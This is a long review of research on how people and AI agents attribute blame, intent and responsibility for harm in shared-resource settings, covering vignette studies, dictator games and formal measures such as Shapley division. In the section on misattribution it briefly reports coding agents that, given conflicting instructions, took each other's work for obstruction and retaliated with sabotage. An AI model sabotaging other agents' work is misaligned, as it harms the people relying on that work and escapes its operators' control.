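# Measuring how AI agents and people attribute blame for harm in shared-resource settings

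## Basic ideas of blame, intent and shared resources

Blame attribution is how an observer decides who is at fault for a harm and how much criticism they deserve. Psychologists have long studied it in people, using short written stories and games played for money. Researchers now ask people similar questions about software agents (any programs that act in a setting), and they ask the software agents too. A shared resource makes blame harder to judge because the harm results from several agents' combined choices.

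Suppose three agents, A, B and C, share 10 units of computing a day. If they draw more than 10 in total, the service shuts down for all of them. Each can choose to draw only 2. One day A draws 6, B draws 4 and C draws 2, for a total of 12, and the service shuts down. An observer can then ask five questions, each of which needs its own answer: who caused the shutdown, whether A intended it, whether A could have foreseen it, how much blame A deserves, and whether anyone should punish A.

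### Cause, intent and foresight

If A had drawn 2, the total would have been 8 and the service would have stayed up. It would also have stayed up if B had drawn 2, because the total would have been exactly 10. So A and B could each have prevented the shutdown alone, although A drew 50% more than B. C had already drawn the modest amount and could have helped only by drawing nothing. Causal responsibility is how far an agent's action contributed to an outcome, whatever the agent intended, and formal measures turn comparisons like these into shares. The word "responsibility" is too ambiguous to use alone. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, points out that researchers have used it to mean mere causation, a duty (as in who is responsible for cleaning up) and blame.

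The question of intent here is whether A meant to bring the service down. A presumably meant to take 6 units, but may not have meant to cause the shutdown. Cushman (2008) gives a standard philosophical definition in *Crime and punishment*, on which an agent brings about an outcome intentionally when the agent both foresees and desires it. People don't always use the word this way. In a well-known experiment that Guglielmo describes, a chief executive adopts a profitable programme and says he does not care at all that it will harm the environment. Most people said he harmed it intentionally, but when the programme helped the environment instead, most said the help was unintentional. However, people rarely chose the word "intentional" for the harm when they could say instead that he brought it about knowingly. Answers to a yes-or-no question about whether A "meant it" may therefore reflect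 A's knowledge as much as A's aims.

Foresight covers both what A expected and what A could have expected. If A could not see the other draws and assumed that B and C would take 2 each, then taking 6 looked safe because the total would be exactly 10. A can still be blamed, however. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* notes that people will blame someone for an unforeseen harm if they think the person could or should have foreseen it.

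Foresight also affects judgements of cause. In the three experiments of *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation*, participants rated an actor with relevant knowledge as more of a cause than an ignorant actor who did the same thing. They could also think of more ways the knowledgeable actor might have prevented the outcome. An observer who learns that A had read the usage meter may thus rate A as more of a cause, although the 6 units are the same either way.

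### Blame and punishment

Blame is a negative judgement of an agent for a harm, usually based on cause, intent and what the agent could foresee. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, propose an order in which people consider these. The observer notices that something has broken a norm and looks for an agent who caused it. If there is none, the observer may be angry but has nobody to blame. If an agent played even a modest causal part, the observer asks whether the agent acted intentionally. For an intentional harm, the observer then considers the agent's reasons, which can justify the act or make it worse. For an unintentional harm, the observer asks whether the agent had a duty to prevent it and the capacity to do so, which includes the capacity to foresee it. This order is only a default, and an observer who already knows the agent's reasons can skip the earlier steps.

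Malle and colleagues also distinguish wrongness, which is a judgment about an act, from blame, which is a judgment about an agent. People can call an act wrong without giving a reason, but they have to be able to explain why they blame someone.

Cushman measured how far such verdicts diverge. Volunteers on a website read stories that varied in whether an agent believed an act would hurt someone, wanted it to, and caused harm. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding, and the heat may burn his hand. A separate group of 160 people answered each question on a seven-point scale. In the first two experiments, the victim was unharmed whenever the agent did not cause harm. In the third, the victim always suffered the harm, but sometimes from another source. For example, the partner lets go of Jenny's piece and then picks up a different piece of hot metal. The figures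 are the percentages of the variation in average ratings that each factor explained.

| Question | What varied besides belief and desire | Belief | Desire | Harm or cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong? | Whether harm occurred | 62 | 21 | 3 |
| How permissible? | Whether harm occurred | 63 | 21 | 3 |
| How much blame? | Whether harm occurred | 50 | 13 | 22 |
| How much punishment? | Whether harm occurred | 38 | 30 | 20 |
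| How wrong? | Whether the agent caused the harm | 64 | 18 | 6 |
| How much blame? | Whether the agent caused the harm | 25 | 3 | 56 |
| How much punishment? | Whether the agent caused the harm | 36 | 10 | 36 |

Whether harm occurred had little effect on how wrong people judged an act to be, but it explained about a fifth of the variation in blame and punishment. If C had drawn nothing that day, A's draw would have been the same, but the total would have been 10 and the service would have stayed up. Based on Cushman's results, people would judge A's draw to be about as wrong as in the original case but would blame A less.

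In the third experiment, people blamed an agent who tried and failed to cause harm less when the victim suffered the same harm from another cause than when the victim was unharmed. So if A drew 6 in the hope of crashing the service, but a power cut took it down first, people might blame A less than if the service had kept running. Cushman explains this by two competing processes. In one, people start from the harm, look for whoever caused it, and clear everyone else. In the other, they start from the act and consider the agent's mental state. When no harm has occurred, there is no cause to look for, so people base their blame on the agent's bad intentions.

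Later work complicates this account. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, agree that outcomes affect blame and punishment far more than wrongness, but they cite evidence that this is partly because a severe harm leads observers to infer that the agent was careless. Nobes et al. (2023) had 300 people judge a man who accidentally killed a suspected intruder. The victim's actual identity affected their judgements only slightly, while how negligent they thought the man was had a substantial effect. *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics* predicted that intent would affect wrongness more than blame, but did not find this difference. In that study, harm and causation each made judgements more severe, though by much less than intent did. Overall, people's beliefs about the agent's mind seem to matter most, and a bad outcome seems to count partly because people infer carelessness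 from it. Cushman's readers had little need to make that inference because the stories stated what the agent believed and wanted, whereas someone looking at A's draw isn't told either.

Punishment is an act that makes A worse off. An observer can blame A without acting on it, and B and C can stop sharing with A instead of punishing A. *To Punish or to Leave* treats punishing a partner and leaving one as separate responses. It predicts that punishment will depend on both intent and outcome, while leaving will depend on intent alone, on the grounds that a partner's intentions are a better guide to future behaviour than an accident is. Blame also doesn't determine who should pay for the damage. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, distinguishes moral blame from financial responsibility.

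### Four explanations of one draw

Suppose the observer has only the log, which reads 6, 4, 2. A's draw may have been an accident, caused by a slip, a software fault, or a wrong guess about what B and C would take. A may have acted out of self-interest, wanting the capacity and accepting the risk to the others. A may have been following an instruction, such as to finish a large job that day, while B had an instruction that required the same units. Or A may have wanted B and C to lose the service.

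These explanations warrant very different amounts of blame. If the harm was an accident, blame depends on whether A had a duty to prevent it and the capacity to do so. For a deliberate draw, a self-interest attribution is the judgement that A acted for its own gain, with the harm as a side effect, and a harmful-intent attribution is the judgement that A acted in order to hurt someone. If A was obeying an order, the observer also considers whoever gave it, though this may not reduce A's blame much. In the studies in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, participants judged the person who carried out a crime to be more of a cause, and more blameworthy, than the person who solicited it, although criminal law does not treat the one who carries it out as inherently more culpable.

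The payoffs in shared-resource settings make the four hard to tell apart. Weber and Messick, in *Conflicting Interests in Social Life*, describe a social dilemma as a conflict between individuals' short-term interests and the longer-term interests of their group. Selfish behaviour benefits the individual more in the short run whatever the others do, yet everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all are selfish. A common-pool resource, which several agents can draw on and which each draw reduces for the others, often creates this conflict. A greedy draw hurts the others even if A never thinks about them, and a spiteful draw gives A extra units even if A has no use for them, so A's draw of 6 could be either. The harm is also weak evidence of motive, since A's draw crashed the service only because B took 4. A lost the service too, which counts somewhat against deliberate sabotage, but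 some agents will accept a loss to hurt others.

People who play these games do not clearly separate motives either. In *Attributions about self and others in commons dilemmas*, Hine and Gifford (1996) had 171 people manage a shared, self-regenerating resource in groups of five or six and explain their own and others' behaviour by ignorance, fear, greed or concern for others. When the pool ran down quickly, participants gave more weight to ignorance, fear and greed alike, and less to concern for others. None of the four is a wish to harm, so the study could not show whether participants attributed harmful intent. In *Why did they claim too much?* (2008), with 200 participants, ratings of concern for others, fear, greed and efficiency correlated so strongly that the researchers interpreted them as one prosocial orientation.

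Wrongly attributing blame matters because it can set off retaliation. A player who permanently stops cooperating after one defection will do so even if the defection was a mistake. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes such punitive strategies as highly sensitive to false signals of defection. Conflicting instructions can also lead agents to misattribute blame and retaliate. Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions* quotes a report by the AI developer Anthropic of coding agents that mistook one another's work for deliberate obstruction and turned to sabotage.

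### Games, written cases and real money

To study these judgements, researchers need events whose facts they control. The simplest tool is the vignette, a short written story such as Jenny's. The researcher changes one fact at a time, and readers rate the characters.

In a dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum with another. The receiver makes no decisions, so the dictator cannot be responding to something the receiver did or seeking a favour in return. Raihani and Bell (2017), in *Paranoia and the social representation of others*, had dictators either split $0.50 evenly or keep it all. Receivers and uninvolved observers then rated, from 1 to 100, how much the dictator wanted to earn more (a self-interest attribution) and how much the dictator wanted to reduce the receiver's bonus (a harmful-intent attribution).

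In a trembling-hand game, a player can cause an outcome by accident. *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) describes a version in which an allocator divides $10 with another player by choosing one of three dice to roll. The dice favour a selfish, a fair or a generous split, but any of them can produce any of the splits. The choice of die shows which kind of split the allocator intended, even when the roll produces a different one.

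In a common-pool resource game, several players harvest from one limited stock. The game often runs for many rounds with some regrowth in between, so heavy harvesting now leaves less for everyone later. Researchers can add third-party punishment after any of these games, letting an observer whom the allocation did not affect take money from a player, usually at some cost to the observer.

Researchers "incentivise" a task by paying participants according to the choices made in the game, because a story about strangers may not provoke the reactions they want to study. Raihani and Bell describe an earlier team that expected highly paranoid people to see more intent in a vignette about deliberate harm, but found that they saw less. The team suspected that third-person stories had not engaged participants' concerns about themselves. In Raihani and Bell's game, a selfish dictator cost the receiver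 a real 25 cents. Every participant later made a dictator's choice too, so the researchers could truthfully say that the other players were real. In an ordinary dictator game, however, researchers cannot pay receivers for judging the dictator's motive correctly, because the motive is not recorded. The trembling-hand game partly solves this problem, since the dictator's choice of die is recorded.

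Researchers have studied how people judge other people, how people judge software agents, and how software agents make such judgments themselves. Research on people judging people is the oldest and supplies nearly all the evidence so far. In a typical case of people judging software agents, from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user sets a harmless goal, an AI system picks harmful means, and participants rate cause, blame and foreseeability separately for the user and the system. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), software agents worked with a partner and divided the credit or blame between themselves and the partner after each trial.

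Most of the software judges are language-model agents, whose choices come from a large language model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe such an agent as a model inside software that repeatedly plans, acts and observes the result. They use "planning" and "pursuing objectives" to describe a pattern of behaviour, without implying human-like understanding or intent. If A is a program, whether A meant to crash the service may have no good answer, but an observer can still believe that A did, and researchers can measure that belief.

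## Formal measures of responsibility

Researchers need a reference answer to mark an observer's judgement right or wrong. Computer scientists have proposed several formulas that calculate each agent's responsibility from a description of the event. All of them start from counterfactual contribution, the difference an agent would have made to the outcome by acting otherwise. Their results differ when several agents could have prevented the harm, or when an agent did not know what the others would do.

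The calculations below use the same shutdown as before, in which A, B and C drew 6, 4 and 2 units against a limit of 10. Unless stated otherwise, each agent's alternative was to draw 2 units.

### Degree of responsibility

The simplest test of cause is whether the outcome would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise. This test fails when more agents contributed than the outcome needed. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made a difference, yet the voters elected him between them. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by counting how many other things would have to change before one agent's action became decisive. Their degree of responsibility is

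1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of such changes. An agent whose action was not a cause at all gets 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch changed the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

In the shutdown, A and B each get 1 because either could have kept the service up alone. C gets 0 because C had already drawn 2. These numbers add up to 2, so they are not shares of a fixed total. If A and B had each drawn 8, neither could have prevented the shutdown alone, because cutting one draw to 2 would still leave a total of 12. One other draw would have to change first, so each would get 1/2. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) cites evidence that the degree qualitatively, but only qualitatively, matches how people allocate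 responsibility.

The degree of responsibility depends on the facts, including facts the agent could not have known. Chockler and Halpern therefore also define a degree of blame, which is the agent's average degree of responsibility across the situations the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle has live bullets but not which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thought all the rifles equally likely to be the live one, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

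### Blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the cost of acting otherwise. They compare the action the agent took, a, with an alternative, a′:

δ = max(0, Pr(harm if a) − Pr(harm if a′))

blameworthiness = δ × [N − max(0, cost of a′ − cost of a)] / N

The probabilities are the ones the agent assigned before acting. N is larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less cost matters. If there are several alternatives, the agent's blameworthiness is the highest value that any of them gives.

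Suppose B believes that A will draw 2 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2, and is sure that C will draw 2. If B draws 4, the total will be either 8 or 12, so B sees a 0.2 chance of a shutdown. If B draws 2, the total will be at most 10, so there is no chance of one. Ignoring cost, B's blameworthiness for drawing 4 is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2. If B had known that A would draw 6, B's blameworthiness would have been 1, but B's causal responsibility would have been the same.

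Now suppose that drawing 2 would have left B with unfinished work worth 5 points, that drawing 4 cost nothing, and that N is 10. B's blameworthiness falls to 0.2 × 5/10 = 0.1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include cost because of cases like Bob's. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and people do not usually blame him, even though his choice determined whether Tom died. The theory does not fix N, and if N were 20, B's blameworthiness would be 0.15. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the size of the reduction is somewhat subjective.

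An agent's blameworthiness also depends on whose beliefs go into the formula. If A assumed that B and C would take 2 each, A's blameworthiness is 0. But people also blame agents for harms they should have foreseen, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let an observer use the beliefs that the agent ought to have had. If A should have seen an even chance that B would take 4, A's blameworthiness is 0.5. Researchers who use this formula therefore have to decide what a reasonable agent would have believed, and observers may well disagree about that.

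### Dividing a group's blame

Individual blameworthiness can be low for every agent when each expects the others to cause the harm anyway. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe 100 fishermen who share a lake where all the fish will die out if at least 10 fishermen overfish. Each thinks it very likely that at least 10 others will, so they all overfish and the fish die out. None thought holding back would make much difference, so each has a blameworthiness close to 0, although the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame. The same happens if A and B each draw 8 and each knows what the other will do.

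Friedenberg and Halpern's solution is to calculate blameworthiness for groups first. The formula has the same form, but it compares the chance of harm as things stood with the chance if the group had coordinated, and its cost term includes the cost of coordinating. If the fishermen have no common language, coordination is nearly impossible and the group's blameworthiness is close to 0. If they could have set up an effective fine for overfishing at little cost, the group's blameworthiness is high.

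They then divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint gain or cost. Imagine that the agents join a group one at a time, and that each receives the amount by which joining raises the group's blameworthiness. An agent's Shapley value is the average of this amount over every possible order of joining. If v(S) is the blameworthiness of group S and there are n agents, agent i's share is the sum, over every group S that includes i, of

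(|S| − 1)! × (n − |S|)! / n! × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

where |S| is the number of agents in S.

In the shutdown, if the agents knew one another's draws and cost is ignored, any group that includes A or B has a blameworthiness of 1, and C alone has 0. In each of the six orders in which the agents can join the group, whichever of A and B joins first raises its blameworthiness from 0 to 1, and the other two agents add nothing. A joins before B in three of the orders, so A and B each have a share of 1/2 and C has 0.

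The main argument for this rule is a proof that it is the only division that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the whole group's blame. Renaming the agents must not change their shares. And if an agent adds at least as much to every group's blame in one case as in another, its share in the first case must be at least as large as in the second. The first condition is open to dispute. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher Cooper, who compares collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients, so no ingredient accounts for a definite part of it.

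The division also depends on how agents could have influenced one another. In another of their examples, a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven, and five members vote no. One of the five, who believed that members could apply social pressure, at a cost, to make a yes vote more likely, has a blameworthiness of about 0.073. A member with the same beliefs and costs who voted yes still gets about 0.022, because she could have applied pressure too. C's share of 0 therefore depends on C having controlled only C's own draw. If C could have talked A into drawing 2 at no cost, C could have prevented the shutdown alone, and each agent's share would be 1/3.

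### Sequences and chance

Friedenberg and Halpern's model allows each agent only one action, but agents often draw on a shared resource repeatedly, and an early draw can affect what is left later. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) therefore assign blame for policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state. They study teams that share a goal. They divide the team's loss among the agents, defining it as the team's expected reward under the best joint policy minus its expected reward under the policies the agents followed.

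The Shapley value can assign an agent more blame when it improves the team's result. Suppose A and B produce 10 units of work if both follow plan X, 4 if both follow plan Y, and nothing if their plans differ. B is following Y. If A follows X, the team falls 10 units short of its best result, and A's Shapley share of that loss is 2. If A switches to Y, the loss drops to 6 but A's share rises to 3, because both agents would now have to change plans to reach the best result, so they split the loss equally. An agent trying to minimise its blame would therefore keep following X.

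The Banzhaf index, a similar rule that weights every group equally, has a different problem because the blame it assigns can add up to more than the harm. If A, B and C each draw 5, two of them would have to cut back to 2 to keep the service up. The Shapley value gives each agent 1/3 of the blame, but the Banzhaf index gives each 1/2, for a total of one and a half times the harm. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that avoids both problems but leaves part of the loss unassigned. They also argue that an agent should not get more blame just because the observer is unsure of the agents' policies. In their simulations, methods that assigned more blame in total were usually less robust to this uncertainty, which is a concern when judging agents from a short log.

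Chance can also come between an agent's choice and the outcome. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, consider two vehicles approaching a snowy junction. If vehicle 1 brakes, it has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop, and vehicle 2 has a 0.6 chance. They will certainly crash if neither brakes. For each group of vehicles, Mu and Najib hold that group's choices fixed and find the lowest crash probability the others could still achieve:

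- 1 if both choices are fixed
- 0.6 if only vehicle 1's is fixed
- 0.2 if only vehicle 2's is fixed
- 0.12 if neither is fixed

The Shapley value then assigns a responsibility of 0.64 to vehicle 1 and 0.24 to vehicle 2. Vehicle 1 gets more because its braking was more likely to work. The total is 0.88 because a 0.12 chance of a crash would have remained even if both had braked.

Mu and Najib also describe responsibility-aware agents, which count expected responsibility among their costs. Such an agent maximises

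expected payoff − λ × responsibility

where λ sets how heavily responsibility counts. Suppose A draws 2 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2, and two extra units are worth 2 points to B. If B draws 4, there is a 0.2 chance of a shutdown, and Mu and Najib's method gives A and B 0.1 each. Leaving aside what B would lose in a shutdown, B takes the extra units if λ is below 20. If A is certain to draw 6, B's responsibility is 0.5, so B takes them only if λ is below 4.

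The choice of measure affects behaviour as well as judgement. A penalty based on individual blameworthiness would barely restrain the fishermen, because each would expect almost no penalty. Mu and Najib show how to find a Nash equilibrium for responsibility-aware agents, meaning a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. However, their worked example is unreliable, because its formulas give vehicle 1 no responsibility whatever the vehicles do, while their earlier calculation gave it 0.64 when neither braked.

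### Where the measures disagree

A cruder measure is each agent's share of the excess, meaning the units drawn beyond the alternative. A drew 4 extra units and B drew 2, so their shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and C's is 0. The table compares this share with the other measures in four cases, with results in the order A, B, C. The blameworthiness figures leave out cost and are for the case where each agent knew the others' draws.

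| Draws | Alternative | Degree of responsibility | Individual blameworthiness | Shapley division | Share of excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 2 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 |
| 8, 8, 2 | 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

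In the original case, A's larger draw raises A's share of the excess but not A's Shapley share, because a shutdown is all or nothing and either agent could have prevented it. If each extra unit instead slowed the service by the same amount, the Shapley shares would also be 2/3, 1/3 and 0. So the right division depends partly on how the harm grows with use.

Changing the alternative from 2 to 0 makes C as responsible as A and B on every measure except the share of the excess. An observer cannot tell from the log whether C could reasonably have been expected to draw nothing.

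An agent's degree of responsibility also depends on the causal model, the set of equations linking the agents' actions to the outcome. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Chockler and Halpern show that if the model includes only who threw, both throws are causes and Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the model also includes whose rock hit, her degree rises to 1 and Billy's is 0. The choice of model raises the same issue when A's request crashes the service in the morning, before a request from B that would have crashed it in the afternoon.

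Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, object to clearing Billy because doing so requires imagining that he throws and misses, which neither thrower chose. They hold both throwers equally responsible, as they would two assassins who shoot the same person without knowing about each other. They also distinguish causal responsibility from strategic responsibility. An agent is strategically responsible only if, given what it knew, it could have guaranteed that the harm would not happen. Suppose A could have drawn up to 8 and B could not see A's draw. B could not have guaranteed that the service stayed up by drawing 2, so B alone is causally but not strategically responsible.

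The figures in the table do not depend on what each agent was entitled to. If the rules had given A a quota of 6 and B a quota of 2, many observers would blame B alone, but the figures would be the same. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that accounts for what is normal, because normality is well known to affect people's causal judgements. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that they have not built norms into their measure.

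### Representing intent

Most of these measures also leave out intent. Chockler and Halpern exclude it by design, and Baier and colleagues avoid the word "blameworthiness" partly because they do not analyse intent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately from blameworthiness. Roughly, they say that an agent intends an outcome if the agent would not have taken the action had it made no difference to that outcome. They work out what the agent would have done by assuming that it maximises expected utility, the average payoff weighted by probability.

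This definition can distinguish self-interest from harmful intent. Suppose A thinks that drawing 6 units has a 50% chance of causing a shutdown and that drawing 2 has none. If A is self-interested, A gains 8 points from the four extra units and loses 10 points if there is a shutdown. The expected value of drawing 6 is then 8 − 0.5 × 10 = 3 points higher than that of drawing 2, so A draws 6. If the draw could not affect the shutdown, A would still draw 6 for the extra units, so A did not intend the shutdown.

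If A is spiteful, A has no use for the extra units, loses 4 points by drawing them and gains 10 points from a shutdown. Drawing 6 is worth 5 − 4 = 1 point more than drawing 2, so A again draws 6. But if the draw could not affect the shutdown, A would draw 2 to avoid losing the 4 points. The spiteful A therefore intended the shutdown.

Mixed motives are harder to classify. An agent who wanted the units and would also have enjoyed the shutdown would have drawn 6 whether or not the draw could cause a shutdown. So on this rough definition the agent did not intend the shutdown, even though it foresaw that the shutdown might happen and wanted it to.

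If one strategic agent had acted differently, others might have too. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) represents this with causal games, which are diagrams in which arrows link chance events, decisions and payoffs. An extended version adds a variable for each agent's decision rule, so that one agent's rule can depend on another's. Researchers can then model a change made before the agents settle on their rules, so that they adapt to it, or afterwards, so that they keep the same rules.

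Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a ban on UK home insurers charging new and existing customers different prices. The regulator expected renewal prices to fall. In the model, the firms know about the ban before they set prices, and renewal prices rise from £244 to £250 or £288. Testing intent also requires a change that the agents know about beforehand, because the test depends on what A would have chosen if A's draw could not have affected the shutdown.

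Hammond and colleagues say that causal games cover the earlier models of blame and intent. But researchers cannot use a causal game to infer a motive from behaviour alone. They also have to supply the agents' payoffs and the principle by which the agents choose, and if the game has several equilibria, the answer may depend on which one the agents are in. Researchers can write the payoffs of a simple computer player, but they have to assume or estimate those of a person or a language-model agent.

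### What the measures can certify

Researchers must specify the limit, the draws, each agent's alternative and what each agent knew before they can use these formulas to mark an answer right or wrong. If the alternative in the original case is 2, an observer who holds C more responsible than A or B contradicts every measure in the table. An observer who holds A more responsible than B contradicts the Shapley division but agrees with the share of the excess, so researchers would have to justify choosing one measure over the other before calling that answer a mistake.

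A safer test is whether judgements move in the right direction. Under both Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure and Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, observers should blame B less if they learn that B had good reason to expect A to draw 2. A language model could pass this test without its ratings matching either formula's numbers.

Motive needs separate evidence, because the self-interested A and the spiteful A produce the same log. Researchers can create a motive by programming a player's payoffs, or record a choice that partly reveals one, such as the choice of die in the trembling-hand game. They can then check whether an observer judged the motive correctly, but not whether the observer assigned the correct amount of blame. An observer who blames B for exceeding a quota may disagree with all the formulas without being wrong about the facts.

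## Money-allocation games among people

In an allocation game, researchers know which options a player had, which one the player chose and how much money it cost someone else. They can then ask the person who lost money, or an observer, to explain the choice. Much of this work comes from psychologists who study paranoia. Paranoid people tend to think that others mean them harm, and a selfish choice in a game gives every participant the same ambiguous act to interpret.

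### Rating a dictator's motives

Raihani and Bell recruited 3,229 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small paid tasks. Participants rated 32 statements describing suspicious or persecutory thoughts, which gave each a paranoia score between 32 and 160. At least five days later, the researchers invited them back to play a dictator game. About a quarter did not return or failed the comprehension questions, which left 1,274 receivers and 1,123 uninvolved observers.

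In both versions of the game, the dictator could split $0.50 evenly with the receiver or end up with all of it. Some pairs played a version in which the money started with the dictator, who could give half of it away. In the other version, it started with the receiver, and the dictator could take half or all of it. The instructions never used the words "fair" or "unfair". After learning what the dictator had done, each participant rated the dictator's self-interest and harmful intent (a wish to reduce the receiver's bonus) on separate sliders from 1 to 100, both starting at 50.

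The average rating was 72.5 for self-interest and 20.5 for harmful intent. Raihani and Bell sorted the ratings into ordered bands and estimated that an unfair decision multiplied the odds of a higher band by about 42 for self-interest, but only by about 1.8 for harmful intent. So most people who saw a dictator keep everything concluded that the dictator wanted the money, and far fewer also suspected malice.

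Participants also attributed more harmful intent to taking than to declining to give. Taking multiplied the odds of a higher harmful-intent rating by about 2.2, a larger effect than unfairness had, and did so even when the dictator took only half and left the two players equal. The question is problematic, however, because taking money from a receiver always reduces the receiver's bonus, so some participants may have been rating what the dictator did instead of what the dictator wanted.

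Paranoia affected ratings of harmful intent much more than ratings of self-interest. An increase of two standard deviations in paranoia score, or about 46 points, multiplied the odds of a higher harmful-intent rating by about 2.3. Paranoia had no reliable overall effect on self-interest ratings, although the most paranoid quarter of participants saw more self-interest in fair dictators than other people did. Highly paranoid participants saw more harmful intent in both fair and unfair dictators, and they distinguished less between giving and taking. Two people can therefore agree that a dictator was greedy in the same allocation but disagree about whether the dictator was malicious, a difference that a single scale from "selfish" to "spiteful" would not capture.

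These results don't show that the paranoid participants were wrong, because nobody recorded the dictators' motives. Raihani and Bell also did not ask participants whether other people had mistreated them in the past. Such mistreatment might have made their suspicion reasonable.

### Repeated play, status and group

Because a single selfish choice is weak evidence of a person's motives, Barnby, Deeley and colleagues (2020), in *Paranoia, sensitization and social inference*, had British participants play six rounds in a row against each of three dictators. Participants started each round with £0.10. One dictator always took half, one always took all of it, and one did each with equal probability. A cartoon face identified each dictator, and participants rated both motives after every round. The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with 812 people and then with 885 others.

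| Average harmful-intent rating | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator who always took half | 24.3 | 21.4 |
| Dictator who always took everything | 53.5 | 46.6 |

These ratings of the unfair dictator are far above the 20.5 average in the one-round game. The comparison is loose, since that average also covers fair dictators and about half of its participants saw a dictator give instead of take. But over the six rounds of the repeated game, ratings rose for the unfair dictator and fell for the fair one, so people seem to treat repeated selfish choices as evidence of ill will. Such choices aren't very good evidence of it, because a purely greedy dictator would also take everything six times.

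The judgement also depended on which partners participants had already met. Participants who met the unfair dictator first rated that dictator an estimated 16.7 points less harmful than did participants who had already met a fairer one. People apparently judged an allocation partly against what they had seen others do. If the same holds for a shared service, B's draw of 4 units would look worse after a week in which everyone drew 2 than after a week of heavy use.

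More paranoid participants again gave higher harmful-intent ratings, but paranoia had no effect on self-interest ratings. They also tended to reach a high harmful-intent rating in an earlier round than others, although this result was less consistent between the two studies. In the combined data, their ratings of the fair dictator fell slightly more over the six rounds than other people's did, so their suspicions were not fixed. The second study also measured anxiety, worry and sensitivity to other people's behaviour. Barnby and colleagues expected these to raise harmful-intent ratings, but they did not.

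The dictator's identity also matters. Saalfeld, Ramadan and colleagues (2018), in *Experimentally induced social threat increases paranoid thinking*, asked Americans to rate their social status on a ladder and their politics on a scale from liberal to conservative. Later, 1,242 of them played as receivers after learning whether the dictator's status was higher than, lower than or equal to their own. In a separate game, 1,308 learned whether the dictator's politics were similar to theirs or different. The dictator could send them $0.25 out of $0.50, or nothing.

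Participants saw more harmful intent in dictators of higher status and in political opponents, but lower status made no difference. The effect of higher status was a little over a quarter as large as the effect of an unfair decision, and the effect of political difference was about two fifths as large. Paranoid participants gave higher ratings throughout, but status and politics affected their ratings about as much as everyone else's. The researchers told players in the political game that the dictator knew both players' politics, but forgot to say anything equivalent in the status game. This makes the status result harder to interpret, because receivers could not be sure that the dictator knew whose status was higher.

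Saalfeld and colleagues also report that about 4% of participants in the status game still got a comprehension question wrong on a second attempt. Failing a question raised harmful-intent ratings by more than an unfair decision did. Confused people may be more suspicious, but it is at least as likely that some of them left the slider near 50, far above the typical rating. If one group understands the game less well than another, a researcher comparing them could mistake confusion for a tendency to see malice.

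### When the outcome is partly luck

In all of these games the dictator gets exactly the allocation that the dictator chose. Cushman and colleagues separated the choice from the result with their trembling-hand game. Player 1 is the allocator, and the three dice have these chances:

| Die | Player 1 gets $10 | Each player gets $5 | Player 2 gets $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
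| Fair | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 |
| Generous | 1/6 | 1/6 | 4/6 |

Player 2 could then add up to $9 to Player 1's payoff or subtract up to $9 from it, at no cost. Thirty people played as Player 2, and each wrote down a response to all nine combinations of die and result before learning what Player 1 had done. This gave the researchers plenty of data on rare events, such as a selfish result from the generous die. They carried out the responses in only one game in ten, and both players knew this. Because selfishness would usually go unpunished, Player 2 had less reason to think that Player 1 had chosen fairly out of fear of punishment.

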